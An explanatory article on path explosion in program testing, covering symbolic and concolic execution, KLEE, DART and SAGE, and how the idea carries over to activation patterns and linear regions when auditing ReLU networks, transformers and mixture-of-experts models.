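# Path explosion in software testing and its lessons for auditing neural networks

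## What is path explosion, and what corresponds to it in a neural network?

Path explosion is the rapid growth in the number of paths, or different ways a program can run, as the program gets larger. This limits testing, because a program soon has more paths than any computer could try. Software researchers have dealt with the problem since the 1970s. Around 2018, some of them began to treat neural networks, the trained systems behind image recognition and chatbots, in the same way, because the units inside a network can switch on and off in a similarly vast number of combinations. If the similarity holds, methods for testing programs might also work on networks.

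### Paths through a program

A program branches wherever it checks a condition and does one thing if the condition holds and another if it does not. The code below, which calculates the postage for a parcel, contains three branches.

```
price = 10
if weight > 20:  price = price + 15
if abroad:       price = price + 8
if express:      price = price * 2
```

An execution path is the sequence of branch decisions a program takes on one input. *Symbolic Execution for Software Testing* (Cadar and Sen, 2013) represents a path as a string of trues and falses. In this notation, a heavy parcel sent within the country by express follows the path true, false, true. Each of the three conditions can be true or false regardless of the other two, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. With n independent conditions, there are 2ⁿ paths. Thirty conditions, a modest number for a real program, give more than a billion.

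Loops make the problem worse. Suppose the parcel holds several items and the program goes through them one by one, adding a packing fee for each fragile item. For a parcel of ten items, the loop contributes 2¹⁰ combinations of fragile and sturdy, which brings the whole program to 8,192 paths. But the customer chooses the number of items and the code does not cap it, so the number of paths has no upper limit. This can happen even without a condition inside the loop. Cadar and Sen give the example of a loop that adds up numbers for as long as they are positive. Each additional positive number creates another path, without limit.

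Testers count paths because they cannot try every input. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. His argument concerned a tester who treats the device as a black box, and he thought the only alternative was to look at its internal structure. One way to do that is to group inputs by path. All inputs on the same path pass through the same instructions in the same order, so a tester may hope to handle them as one case, with eight cases standing in for every possible parcel.

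For slightly larger programs, the grouping no longer helps enough. The lecture slides *Symbolic execution as search, and the rise of solvers* contain a program of a few lines that reads 100 characters, counts how many are the letter B, and fails if the count is exactly 75. It has 2¹⁰⁰ paths. About 2⁷⁸ of them end in the failure, so the probability that a randomly picked path does is about 2⁻²², or less than one in four million.

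To reach a particular path on purpose, a tester needs its path condition, the set of constraints an input must satisfy to make the program follow that path. For the heavy domestic express parcel, the constraints are that the weight is above 20, the destination is not abroad, and the delivery is express. A constraint solver is a program that looks for values that satisfy all the constraints, or shows that there are none. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (Bailey and Nicholas, 2025) gives a minimal example in which a function doubles a number x and checks whether the result is 12. The constraint is 2x = 12, and the solver returns x = 6. If the constraints contradict each other, such as x above 10 and x below 5, no input follows the path, so 2ⁿ is only the maximum number of paths that inputs can follow.

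Symbolic execution, as King (1976) described it in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*, runs a program on symbols that stand for arbitrary numbers, so its variables hold formulas. At a branch where the condition could go either way, the execution forks. One copy adds the condition to its path condition, and the other adds the opposite. A solver can then turn the path condition at the end of each path into a concrete input. Cadar and Sen work through a program that takes x and y and goes wrong if 2y equals x and x is greater than y + 10. Random inputs would seldom satisfy the equality, but the path condition includes it, so the solver can find x = 30, y = 15. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* that the method would find every unsafe input if the execution could follow every fork to its end and the solver could handle all the formulas.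 Path explosion prevents this. King noted that the tree of forks is infinite for most programs, and later tools explore only some of its paths.

### Neurons that switch on and off

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. Training sets the weights and biases. Most research that applies software testing methods to neural networks concerns one activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which is max(0, u) for a sum u. The neuron is on if the sum is positive, in which case the sum passes through unchanged, and off if the sum is negative, in which case the output is zero. An input's activation pattern is the record of which ReLU neurons are on and which are off for that input.

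Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use a toy network small enough to follow with pencil and paper. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of three neurons each, with all biases at zero. Neurons 1 to 3, the first hidden layer, compute 4x₁ + x₂, −2x₂ and −x₁ + x₂. Here are the sums before ReLU for two different inputs:

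| Neuron | Input (0, 1) | Input (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, on | −1, off |
| 2 | −2, off | 2, on |
| 3 | 1, on | −1, off |
| 4 | 3, on | −14, off |
| 5 | −2, off | 12, on |
| 6 | 8, on | 8, on |

Five of the six neurons are on for one of the two inputs and off for the other. Within a single pattern, though, the network is simple. For every input that shares the pattern of (0, 1), neuron 2 outputs zero, while neurons 1 and 3 pass on their sums unchanged. Neuron 4 weights those two sums by 2 and 1, so it always computes 2(4x₁ + x₂) + (−x₁ + x₂), or 7x₁ + 3x₂, which is a linear function with no conditions. The equivalent of a path condition here is a list of six inequalities, one for each neuron, which an input satisfies exactly when it shares the pattern. The first two are 4x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and −2x₂ < 0.

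In *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) observed that a network normally contains no branching, but that ReLU can be written as an if-statement: if the sum is greater than zero, return the sum; otherwise return zero. They used this to translate a network that reads handwritten digits into an ordinary program, then applied symbolic execution to it. Each branch decision in the program corresponds to one neuron being on or off.

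Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) stated the analogy in general terms in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*. A program has a set of execution paths, they wrote, and a network similarly has a set of activation patterns, each of which is a linear behaviour. They judged it intractable to cover all the patterns because networks of practical size have too many neurons. The number of possible patterns grows with the number of neurons just as the number of paths grows with the number of independent if-statements. Six neurons allow at most 2⁶ = 64 patterns, and 300 allow at most about 10⁹⁰, although some patterns may be impossible, like a program path with contradictory conditions.

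Chatbots use a different kind of network, the transformer language model. It takes a text, split into pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. Other software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Besides ordinary layers of neurons, the model has attention layers, which compute for each token how much to draw on each of the other tokens available to it. These layers use softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into shares adding up to one and has no on and off states. Many language models also use smoother functions than ReLU in their ordinary layers. An on-off pattern therefore describes such a model only in part, if at all.

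Researchers have kept using the analogy anyway. Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, rewrote attention as plain Python code with loops and ordinary conditionals, so that a testing tool could follow execution paths through it. Their transformers classify small images and are much smaller than any language model.

### Finding a failure and vouching for its absence

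A test is a single input to run the system on, and a test suite is a collection of tests. Testers also need an oracle to judge the output, which Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. A crash is enough to show that a program has failed, and for the postage program the published tariff could serve as the oracle. An image classifier usually has nothing comparable, because nobody can write down a rule for which images show a 3, which is why somebody trained a network to do the job. People can label images, but labelling the thousands that a tool generates is expensive.

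Adversarial examples offer a way around this. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, usually on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. If altering one pixel in an image of a 3 changes the network's answer from 3 to something else, the new answer is an error, because the image still shows a 3. Nobody has to label the new image to know this. Sun, Wu and colleagues therefore use what they call a robustness oracle, which flags pairs of inputs that are close together but receive different labels.

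Gopinath and colleagues found such a case when they turned one pixel of a handwritten 3 black and their network read the digit as an 8. Their tool had searched only images with the same activation pattern as the original, so the right and wrong answers came from the same pattern. A test suite with one test for every pattern could still have missed the failure. Testing a program once per path has the same weakness. If the post office refuses parcels above 30 kilograms and the programmer forgot to check for this, the postage program handles a 25-kilogram parcel correctly and a 50-kilogram parcel wrongly, on the same path.

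An audit examines a trained model to find unwanted behaviour or to support a claim that such behaviour is absent or rare. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) separates these two goals for ordinary software. In debug testing, the tester probes wherever defects seem likely, so that programmers can remove them. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs at random, in the proportions in which real users will supply them, and watches for failures. This may be a slow way to find bugs, but it gives an estimate of how often the software will fail. In the paper's mathematical models, the technique that is best at finding failures sometimes leaves the program less reliable than another technique would, because the failures it finds hardly ever occur in use.

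The program that fails on exactly 75 Bs shows how much the two jobs can differ. An auditor who only wants a failure can read the code and type 75 Bs and 25 other letters, without checking the rest of the 2¹⁰⁰ paths. An auditor who wants to declare the program free of failures would be wrong, and could easily run a million random tests without finding out. Failures might well be rare, but only for users whose input resembles the random tests, and the program would fail every time for a customer whose files always contain exactly 75 Bs.

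## How did software testing learn to work despite path explosion?

For about thirty years after King's paper, symbolic execution had little practical use. Then constraint solvers became much faster, and researchers began to combine symbolic execution with ordinary runs of the program being tested. The resulting tools still don't try most paths in a large program, but they find serious bugs because they choose carefully which paths to run and deal with many others in groups.

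### The concolic loop

Concolic testing (the name joins "concrete" and "symbolic") runs a program on an actual input and records the path condition along the way. Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen (2005), in *DART*, explain the method with a function that takes two 32-bit integers, x and y. In simplified form it looks like this:

```
if x != y:
    if 2*x == x + 10:
        fail
```

Only x = 10 satisfies the second condition, so a random x has a chance of one in about 4.3 billion. The tool gets there in two runs:

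1. Run. The tool picks x = 269167349 and y = 889801541 at random. The numbers differ, so the first condition holds. The second does not, and the program ends normally.
2. Record. The path condition for this run is x ≠ y and 2x ≠ x + 10.
3. Negate one branch. The tool keeps the first constraint and reverses the last, which gives x ≠ y and 2x = x + 10.
4. Solve. The solver returns x = 10, and y keeps its old value.
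5. Run again. The program takes the new path and fails.

Any failure found this way is real, because the program has failed on that input. If the tool finds no failure, has no branches left to reverse, and has never had to simplify a constraint, then it has run every path that an input can follow, and no input leads to the failure. DART can finish such a search on a small function in two runs, but on a large program the search practically never ends.

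### Fewer paths, and what they cost

When a tool can't run every path, the order in which it runs them matters. *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, 2008) illustrates this with a program that compares four input characters with the word "bad!" and fails if at least three match. About one in four million random inputs triggers the failure. Five of the program's 16 paths end in it. A depth-first search always reverses the last branch it has not yet reversed. Starting from the input "good", it reaches the failure on the eighth run. In a large program, the same search could run all night and vary only the last few branches of one long path.

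SAGE instead reverses every branch of a run, one at a time. From "good" it gets four new inputs, "bood", "gaod", "godd" and "goo!". It runs all four and continues with whichever executed the most code that no earlier run had reached. SAGE works on runs of hundreds of millions of instructions, where recording a path condition is slow, so getting as many new inputs as possible from each one saves time. The method has no real advantage for a 16-path program. But the ranking is a guess, and a branch that leads to no new code goes to the back of the queue even if it leads to a bug.

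*KLEE* (Cadar, Dunbar and Engler, 2008) forks the program at branches, as King's method does, and must then choose which copy to continue. It alternates between two strategies. One favors copies that are close to lines no test has run. The other starts at the top of the tree of forks and picks a side at random at each fork until it reaches a waiting copy. A loop that has produced thousands of copies then gets no larger share of the time than a single copy on the other side of the fork. Alternating protects the search if one strategy gets stuck.

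Loops need a limit of some kind, such as a maximum number of iterations or a time limit. With a limit of 50 iterations, a tool would never find the failure in the program that counts 75 Bs. DART's tests of the Needham-Schroeder protocol show how much the choice of limit can matter. Two computers use this protocol to confirm each other's identity, and it has a known flaw that allows an intruder to pose as one of them. Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen tested an implementation of about 400 lines, with different limits on the number of messages:

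| Messages allowed | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | search complete, no failure |
| 2 | 85 | search complete, no failure |
| 3 | 6,260 | search complete, no failure |
| 4 | 328,459 | attack found after 18 minutes |

The first three results are correct, but only for exchanges of up to three messages. A tester who stopped at three messages would have run thousands of tests, covered every path within that limit, and missed the attack.

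Testing tools can avoid repeating work by storing what they learn about a function as a formula, called a function summary. *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation* (Godefroid, 2007) gives the example of a program with two functions. The first finds the letter a in a text, and the second checks whether a colon follows it. For texts of up to n characters, the whole program has 3n − 1 paths. If the tool explores each function separately and summarizes the first, it needs 2n + 3 runs. For 100 characters, that is 203 runs instead of 299. The saving grows with the number of functions, because path counts that could otherwise multiply across functions only add up when the tool uses summaries.

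Function summaries move the work to the solver. A summary is a list of cases, such as "the first character is an a and the result is 0" or "the second character is the first a and the result is 1". In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the length of the list. Kuznetsov, Kinder and colleagues (2012) argue in *Efficient State Merging in Symbolic Execution* that for a tool that forks, using a precise summary takes about as much work as going through the function again. They accept that summaries save work for concolic tools, which otherwise rerun the whole program for each new branch.

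A loop summary goes further and replaces all the iterations with one formula. Godefroid gives a formula for the search function that holds for texts of any length. Under this formula, the result is position i if the character there is an a and neither an a nor the end of the text comes earlier. A person or a program has to find such a formula first. Kuznetsov and colleagues note that precise tools rarely use this approach, because a formula that is too loose makes the tool report failures that cannot happen.

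### Why merging can make matters worse

State merging combines copies of the program that have reached the same line by different paths. Suppose one branch sets x to 0 when the input is negative, and the other sets it to 5. A tool can continue with two copies, or with one in which x is "0 if the input is negative, otherwise 5". Merging loses no information, and if the tool did it after every branch, the number of copies would hardly grow. But the formulas get harder to solve, because x is now a conditional expression instead of a plain number, and every later condition that involves x may need the solver.

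Kuznetsov and colleagues demonstrate this with `echo`, a Unix utility that prints the words typed after its name. If the first word is "-n", `echo` skips it and leaves out the final line break. After checking for "-n", a symbolic execution tool has two copies, one that will start printing at the second word and one that will start at the first. While the copies are separate, each can compare its position with the number of words by simple arithmetic. If the tool merges them, the position becomes "2 if the first word is -n, otherwise 1", and the tool has to call the solver on every pass through the printing loop. Looking up a character in a word also becomes harder, because the word could be either of two. In their experiments, exploring the whole program took much longer with this merge than without it.

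Other merges in the same program add almost no work. The loop that prints a word can stop after any number of characters, and each possibility creates another copy. These copies differ only in a counter that the program never uses again. With N words of up to L characters, merging at this point reduces about Lᴺ copies to two.

The paper's solution is to estimate, before the search starts, how many later solver calls each variable is likely to affect. The tool merges two copies only if the variables in which they differ are likely to affect few of those calls. Kuznetsov and colleagues added this to KLEE and ran both versions for an hour on each of the GNU core utilities, a set of standard Unix programs that includes `echo`. They estimated that their version explored up to 11 orders of magnitude more paths, because counting the paths inside merged copies exactly would have taken too long. On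 14 utilities it explored fewer paths than plain KLEE, and it crashed on another five.

Exploring far more paths did not mean executing much more code. On utilities that neither version could finish, the merging version executed roughly the same share of statements as plain KLEE. A variant that merged wherever branches rejoined did worse, because it had to finish everything before that point, including long loops, before it could continue. The number of paths explored is therefore a poor guide to how much of the program has been tested.

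Pruning is simpler than merging. Cadar and Sen explain that if a path reaches a point in the program with the same constraints as an earlier path, it will continue in the same way, so the tool can drop it. The tool can also ignore differences in values that the program will not read again, such as the counter in `echo`. By dropping one path early, the tool can avoid exploring exponentially many later ones. However, it has to work out which values later code will read, and it can't prune either of two paths that differ in a value the program will use again.

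### Hard expressions and the hash-guarded branch

Some conditions are too hard for any solver. Godefroid gives the example of a program that fails if x equals hash(y), where a hash function scrambles its input into a number that looks random. A purely symbolic tool can't solve this condition. A concolic tool has just run the program, so it has the actual value of hash(y) for the y it used. It replaces hash(y) with that number, sets x equal to it, keeps y the same, and enters the branch on the next run.

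Concretization replaces a symbolic value with the actual value from the current run. It makes concolic testing possible on real programs, which constantly call system functions that no solver can analyse, but it also causes the tool to miss some paths. In an example from Cadar and Sen, a program checks whether x equals the remainder when y² is divided by 50. With y fixed at 7, the tool finds x = 49 and reaches a new path, but it misses another path that can be reached only with other values of y.

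If the condition is hash(x) = 100 instead, the trick fails. The only unknown is inside the hash, so replacing the expression with its value leaves nothing to solve for. For a weak hash function with few possible outputs, random inputs may eventually work. Cryptographic hash functions are designed so that nobody can work backwards from an output to an input, and a typical one has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, too many to find a match by trying random inputs. Better search order, summaries and merging do not help, because the solver still has to find x. A programmer could put a malicious branch behind a check on the hash of a secret phrase. Someone reading the code could see the branch and what it does, but a tester without the phrase could not make the program enter it.

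### What the tools found

DART's largest test was on oSIP, an internet telephony library with about 30,000 lines of code. Godefroid and colleagues had the tool run each of the library's roughly 600 externally visible functions up to 1,000 times, and it crashed 65% of them. Most of the crashes happened because a function received an address that pointed to nothing and used it without checking. It was hard to decide whether these were bugs, because the documentation did not specify which functions had to accept such an address. One crash was clearly serious, because a message of more than 2.5 megabytes brought down the part of the library that reads incoming messages, so an attacker might have been able to crash telephone software remotely. DART also found an unexpected mistake in the Needham-Schroeder program's optional fix for the known attack. The tool broke the fixed version after about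 22 minutes, and the program's author confirmed that the fix was incomplete.

KLEE was tested on a harder target, the GNU core utilities. These programs are small, but millions of people use them, and their developers had been adding tests for fifteen years. Cadar, Dunbar and Engler ran KLEE for about an hour on each of 89 utilities. The tests it generated executed 84.5% of the lines, compared with 67.7% for the developers' tests. KLEE found ten bugs that crashed a utility, three of which had been there since at least 1992. One of the ten was in `pr`, which divides text into pages for printing. Certain inputs with backspaces made `pr` write past the end of its memory. Across 452 programs, including other Unix utilities, KLEE found 56 serious bugs.

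Comparing line coverage makes KLEE look better than it is in one respect. The developers' tests usually check that the output is correct, while KLEE by itself detects only crashes, other low-level errors, and violations of conditions that programmers have written into the code. To find wrong outputs, Cadar and colleagues compared 67 utilities with independent versions from BusyBox, another collection. If the two versions gave different outputs, at least one was probably wrong. This method found incorrect results, but it requires a second program that does the same job.

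SAGE applied the method to commercial software. It works on compiled programs without needing their source code, and it treats every byte of an input file as a symbol. In early trials at Microsoft, it found more than 30 new bugs in Windows applications, including image processors and media players. Without any information about the file format, it also detected a critical flaw in how Windows handled animated cursors, which extensive fuzzing (testing with very many automatically generated inputs) had missed. Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar (2013), in *Billions and Billions of Constraints*, report that SAGE found one-third of all the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7. By 2013, Microsoft had run it for more than 500 machine-years, the equivalent of 500 computers running for a year. Other fuzzing methods found the remaining two-thirds of the bugs, so even at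 this scale SAGE supplemented simpler testing.

### Rewriting the program first

Two programs can do the same thing and still differ greatly in how hard they are to execute symbolically. *Symbolon* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026) uses a language model to rewrite code so that KLEE, a symbolic execution engine, can explore it more easily. The rewritten program does not have to behave like the original, because it is used only to generate inputs. Symbolon runs those inputs on the original program and keeps the rewrite if they reach more of the original's code.

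One of their examples is a program that reads TIFF image files. Each file records how many entries its directory contains, and this number can be as high as 65,535, so the loop that reads the entries creates a huge number of paths. The test files were only 300 bytes long and had room for at most 23 entries, so the rewrite limits the loop to 23. It also assumes that the file uses one of the two valid byte orders, and removes a line that prints a diagnostic message. Within an hour, KLEE's tests executed 1,660 lines of the original program, up from 1,251.

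Symbolon increased the number of lines executed by a factor of 3.69 on average, across 32 programs and 16 search strategies with 12 hours per run. The rewriting took about 21 minutes and cost less than $12 per program. Symbolon also helped find 21 previously unknown bugs in the Linux kernel by generating descriptions of valid inputs for a fuzzing tool.

Even a large improvement can leave most of a program unexecuted. Zhu and colleagues report that one common search strategy executed an average of 5,336 lines per program after rewriting, roughly 13% of the average program length of about 41,000 lines. A search that assumes the first byte order will also miss any failure that occurs only on files with the second. A rewrite could delete a check like hash(x) = 100 to let KLEE explore the code behind it, but the resulting inputs would still fail the check in the original program.

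### Four claims to test on other systems

Testing can be useful without covering every path. At its peak, KLEE held an average of 51,385 unfinished copies of a core utility in memory. It kept only 3,321 tests for all 89 utilities, about 37 for each, because it saved a test only if the path reached a new statement or branch. This rule would work on another kind of system only if paths that reach something new are more likely to fail. If failures are spread evenly over the paths, choosing paths this way is no better than picking them at random.

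The order of the search affects what it finds. In the Symbolon experiments, the best of the 16 strategies executed 7.4 times as many lines of the original programs as the worst in the same amount of time. For the rewritten programs, the ratio was only 1.7. The choice of strategy should therefore matter more in systems that are hard to search than in those that are easy to search.

Summaries save work only if the system divides into parts that a tool can examine separately. Godefroid points out that his method does exactly what DART does on a program with a single function. In a system where every part depends on most of the others, a summary would have to contain nearly everything and would save little work.

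Finally, Dijkstra's conclusion still holds for a partial search. The bugs it finds don't show how many are left. Zhu and colleagues also checked the original programs for undefined behaviour, meaning operations whose result the C language does not specify. Summed over the 16 strategies, ordinary KLEE tests exposed 333 violations and tests from the rewritten programs exposed 573. The additional violations were already in the original programs, but twelve hours of ordinary searching had not produced inputs that triggered them.

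## How many activation patterns does a network have, and are they like program paths?

A network with N ReLU neurons has 2ᴺ conceivable activation patterns, but often only a tiny fraction of them can occur for any input. That fraction depends on the number of input variables, how the neurons are arranged in layers, and the weights. The patterns that can occur also differ from program paths in ways that matter for testing.

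### Counting the patterns of one layer

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a single layer of three neurons. Neuron A is on if x₁ > 0, neuron B if x₂ > 0, and neuron C if x₁ + x₂ > 1. Three neurons allow 2³ = 8 patterns of on and off, but no input can turn C on while A and B are both off, because two numbers that are zero or less cannot add up to more than 1. The other seven patterns all occur.

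The two inputs are coordinates on a plane, and each neuron corresponds to a straight line. The neuron is on for inputs on one side of the line and off for inputs on the other. The lines divide the plane into linear regions. All inputs in a region share an activation pattern, and the network computes one linear function on them. One line makes two regions, and a second line that crosses it makes four. A third line that crosses both passes through three of those four regions and splits each in two, which makes seven.

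*On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) applied this old geometrical problem to ReLU networks. With more than two inputs, hyperplanes (flat boundaries that cut a space in two) take the place of lines. For n neurons in one layer and d inputs, the maximum number of regions is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. Three neurons and two inputs give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. A layer reaches the maximum only if its hyperplanes are in general position, which for lines means that no two are parallel and no three meet at one point. The six-neuron toy network described earlier falls short of this. All its biases are zero, so the three lines of its first layer meet at the origin and make only six regions.

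For 300 neurons in one layer and five inputs, the formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ regions, compared with 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, conceivable patterns. This reduction depends on the small number of inputs. If a layer has at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum equals 2ⁿ and every pattern can occur. A layer of 300 neurons that receives images of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so the formula does not exclude any of its patterns.

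### How depth multiplies regions

Within one region of the first layer, the second layer receives a linear function of the input, so its neurons have straight boundaries there. The function changes from one region to the next, so the boundaries bend where they cross between regions. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (Su and Liu, 2026) works out the maximum number of regions for two inputs and two layers of three neurons, the same shape as the toy network. The second layer can split each of the first layer's seven regions into at most seven, so the network has at most 49 regions, compared with 64 conceivable patterns.

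With suitable weights, each new layer can multiply the number of regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) explains this as folding. Take a layer with one input x and two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, 2x − 2), and subtract the second from the first. The result rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 1 to 2. Inputs of 0.3 and 1.7 both give 0.3, so later layers compute the same output for both. If a neuron in the next layer switches on when this result reaches 0.3, it creates boundaries at x = 0.3 and x = 1.7. Another such layer can fold the result again and double the number of boundaries.

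Montúfar and colleagues use folding to show how many regions a deep network can have. For d inputs and L layers of n₁, n₂, …, n_L neurons, with at least d neurons in every layer, the maximum number of regions is at least

⌊n₁/d⌋ᵈ × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/d⌋ᵈ × [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, d)],

where the half brackets mean rounding down. Suppose the 300 neurons form six layers of 50, still with five inputs. Each of the first five layers contributes a factor of 10⁵ and the last contributes about 2.4 million, so the right weights give at least 2.4 × 10³¹ regions. In a single layer, the same neurons give at most 2 × 10¹⁰. Slightly changing the weights doesn't remove the extra regions, but Montúfar and colleagues accept that random weights may be very unlikely to produce so many.

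### Why typical networks have far fewer

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, calculated how many patterns to expect from random weights. Their reasoning is easiest to follow with one input. A neuron creates a boundary wherever its sum crosses zero, so it creates many boundaries only if the sum crosses zero many times. Folding achieves this with coordinated weights. With random weights, the sum would have to swing over a wide range, which requires very steep slopes. A typical neuron therefore creates only a few boundaries over a given stretch of input, whichever layer it is in.

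For a network with N neurons and d inputs, where N is at least d, they proved that the expected number of regions per unit of volume in a cube of inputs is at most

(T × N)ᵈ / d!

The constant T depends on how steep the neurons' sums are and how tightly their biases cluster. The proof assumes that:

- the weights and biases are random, with continuous distributions
- no two connections share a weight, which excludes the convolutional networks common in image recognition
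- the steepness of each neuron's sum has a limit on average, including for high powers of the steepness
- the biases do not bunch too closely around any value
- the cube is not too small.

The number of layers does not appear in the formula. For the whole input space, Hanin and Rolnick argue less formally that the average is about Nᵈ/d!, roughly the same as for a single layer. For a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, the different ways of counting give very different results:

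| Count | Number |
|---|---|
| Conceivable patterns, 2⁹⁶ | about 8 × 10²⁸ |
| Regions with weights chosen for folding | at least 35 million |
| Expected regions with random weights, 96²/2 | 4,608 |

Training could in principle push a network towards the higher numbers, and the assumptions are not guaranteed to hold afterwards. Hanin and Rolnick therefore trained this network to memorize random labels for random points, a task where extra regions should help. The number of regions grew by only a small factor. Their other experiments gave similar results, although all used small networks.

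"Surprisingly few" applies mainly to networks with few inputs, because d is the exponent in the formula. For images, researchers usually count regions on a two-dimensional slice of the input space, such as the plane through three images. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) did this for small networks trained in seven ways. It found between 3,653 and 12,817 regions for handwritten digits, and between 8,080 and 78,178 for pictures of clothing. The clothing network with the most regions had nearly ten times as many as the one with the fewest, but was only slightly more accurate (80% versus 76%).

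Real data may produce even fewer patterns. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) counted only the patterns that data points produce in networks with one hidden layer. After training, the number could be much lower than Hanin and Rolnick's estimate.

### How patterns differ from paths

Programmers write a branch for a reason. The postage program has the condition `if abroad` because foreign parcels cost more to send. If the programmer typed 80 instead of 8 as the surcharge, the mistake would affect only paths through that branch, and correcting one line would fix it. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the explicit control logic of ordinary software with neural networks, whose decisions are implicit in their parameters. Nobody assigns a meaning to a ReLU boundary, which is where a weighted sum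 crosses zero. Training sets its position while adjusting all the weights together.

A program's output can also jump at a branch, whereas a ReLU network's output is continuous because a neuron contributes almost nothing when it is just switching on. A domestic parcel of exactly 20 kilograms costs 10 by ordinary delivery, and a slightly heavier one costs 25. In the toy network, neuron 4 computes 7x₁ + 3x₂ when neurons 1 and 3 are on and neuron 2 is off. If neuron 3 switches off, the function becomes 8x₁ + 2x₂. The switch happens where x₁ = x₂, and the two functions are equal there. At (1, 1), for example, both give 10. Testing parcels just below and just above 20 kilograms can expose a wrong condition in the program, but two inputs just either side of a ReLU boundary give nearly the same output.

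An image classifier's label can still change suddenly, because the label depends only on which class has the highest score. The change happens where the two highest scores are equal, which can be inside a linear region.

Another difference is that a program skips the code in branches it does not take, so a test with a domestic parcel gives no information about the foreign surcharge. An ordinary ReLU network calculates every neuron's sum for every input. The closest thing to skipped code is a neuron that is off, because its outgoing weights do not affect the output for that input. A neuron that is on only for rare inputs could therefore cause failures that most tests would miss.

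One test also can't reliably stand for all the inputs in a linear region, as the misread 3 showed earlier. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that a region can contain inputs with several different labels, contrary to an earlier conjecture that this would be unlikely. In its experiments, the region containing an image of a 9 also contained images that the network misclassified as other digits. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack* (2019) found regions containing images that look very different from each other.

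But adversarial examples do not always share a region with the original image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed straight lines from real images to adversarial versions made by a standard attack. These lines crossed into other regions and met more boundaries than lines in random directions. A failure can therefore lie in the same region as a correctly handled input or in a different one. One test input cannot represent a whole region, but a solver can search the region exactly because the network is linear within it.

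But many regions are nearly interchangeable. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) grouped the linear functions of networks that read handwritten digits and replaced each group with one representative. For all but one type of network, between one and ten representatives were enough to keep much of the accuracy. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) argues that the number of regions is a poor measure of a network's complexity because it doesn't reflect their size or how much their functions differ.

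Treating such regions as one is riskier than merging the copies of `echo` that differed only in an unused counter. Even similar linear functions differ, and the difference could change the label of an input whose top two scores are close. Methods that compute one bound for many patterns have to allow for this difference.

### What changes in a transformer

Transformers lack clear on and off states, because softmax and many of their activation functions are smooth. But softmax can come close to an all-or-nothing choice. It normally turns scores of 2 and 1 into shares of about 73% and 27%. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the shares more unequal. At a temperature of 0.1, the higher score gets 99.995%, and its share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. In that limit, attention draws on a single token, and the input space divides into regions according to which token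 has the highest score.

Su and Liu find that, in this limit, the maximum number of regions grows in proportion to Nᴴᴸ for a text of N tokens and a transformer with L layers, each with H attention heads (attention calculations that run side by side). This holds as long as H is smaller than the number of dimensions in which the model represents a token. With two heads and three layers, doubling the length of the text multiplies the maximum by 2⁶ = 64. Real transformers do not run in this limit, so the regions belong to a simplified model. However, they prove that ordinary softmax ranks the tokens in the same order, and that its output approaches that of the simplified model exponentially fast away from the boundaries between regions.

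The inputs are different too. A pixel can get slightly darker, but the smallest change to a text is to add, remove or replace a token. Most points in the space where a language model does its calculations therefore correspond to no text. There are still far too many texts to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, which is more than the conceivable patterns of 300 neurons.

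Text generation is much closer to path explosion in a program, because the model runs again for each new token, like the body of a loop. If two tokens are plausible at each step, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, as many as the paths through the program that counts Bs. The choice between tokens is discrete, and an early choice can change everything that follows. When the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the same prompt can lead to different answers, so running a test once may not be enough.

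### Expert routing as real branching

Some language models also branch inside a single run. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its ordinary layers with sets of alternative blocks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and runs only the few with the highest scores. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reports that all ten top-ranked models with published designs on one leading comparison site worked this way.

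The number of expert combinations is again huge. The open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each and runs eight experts per layer for each token, which allows about 1.4 × 10¹² choices in each layer. Su, Gong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* that, if the experts use ReLU, the maximum number of linear regions in such a layer grows in proportion to the number of possible choices.

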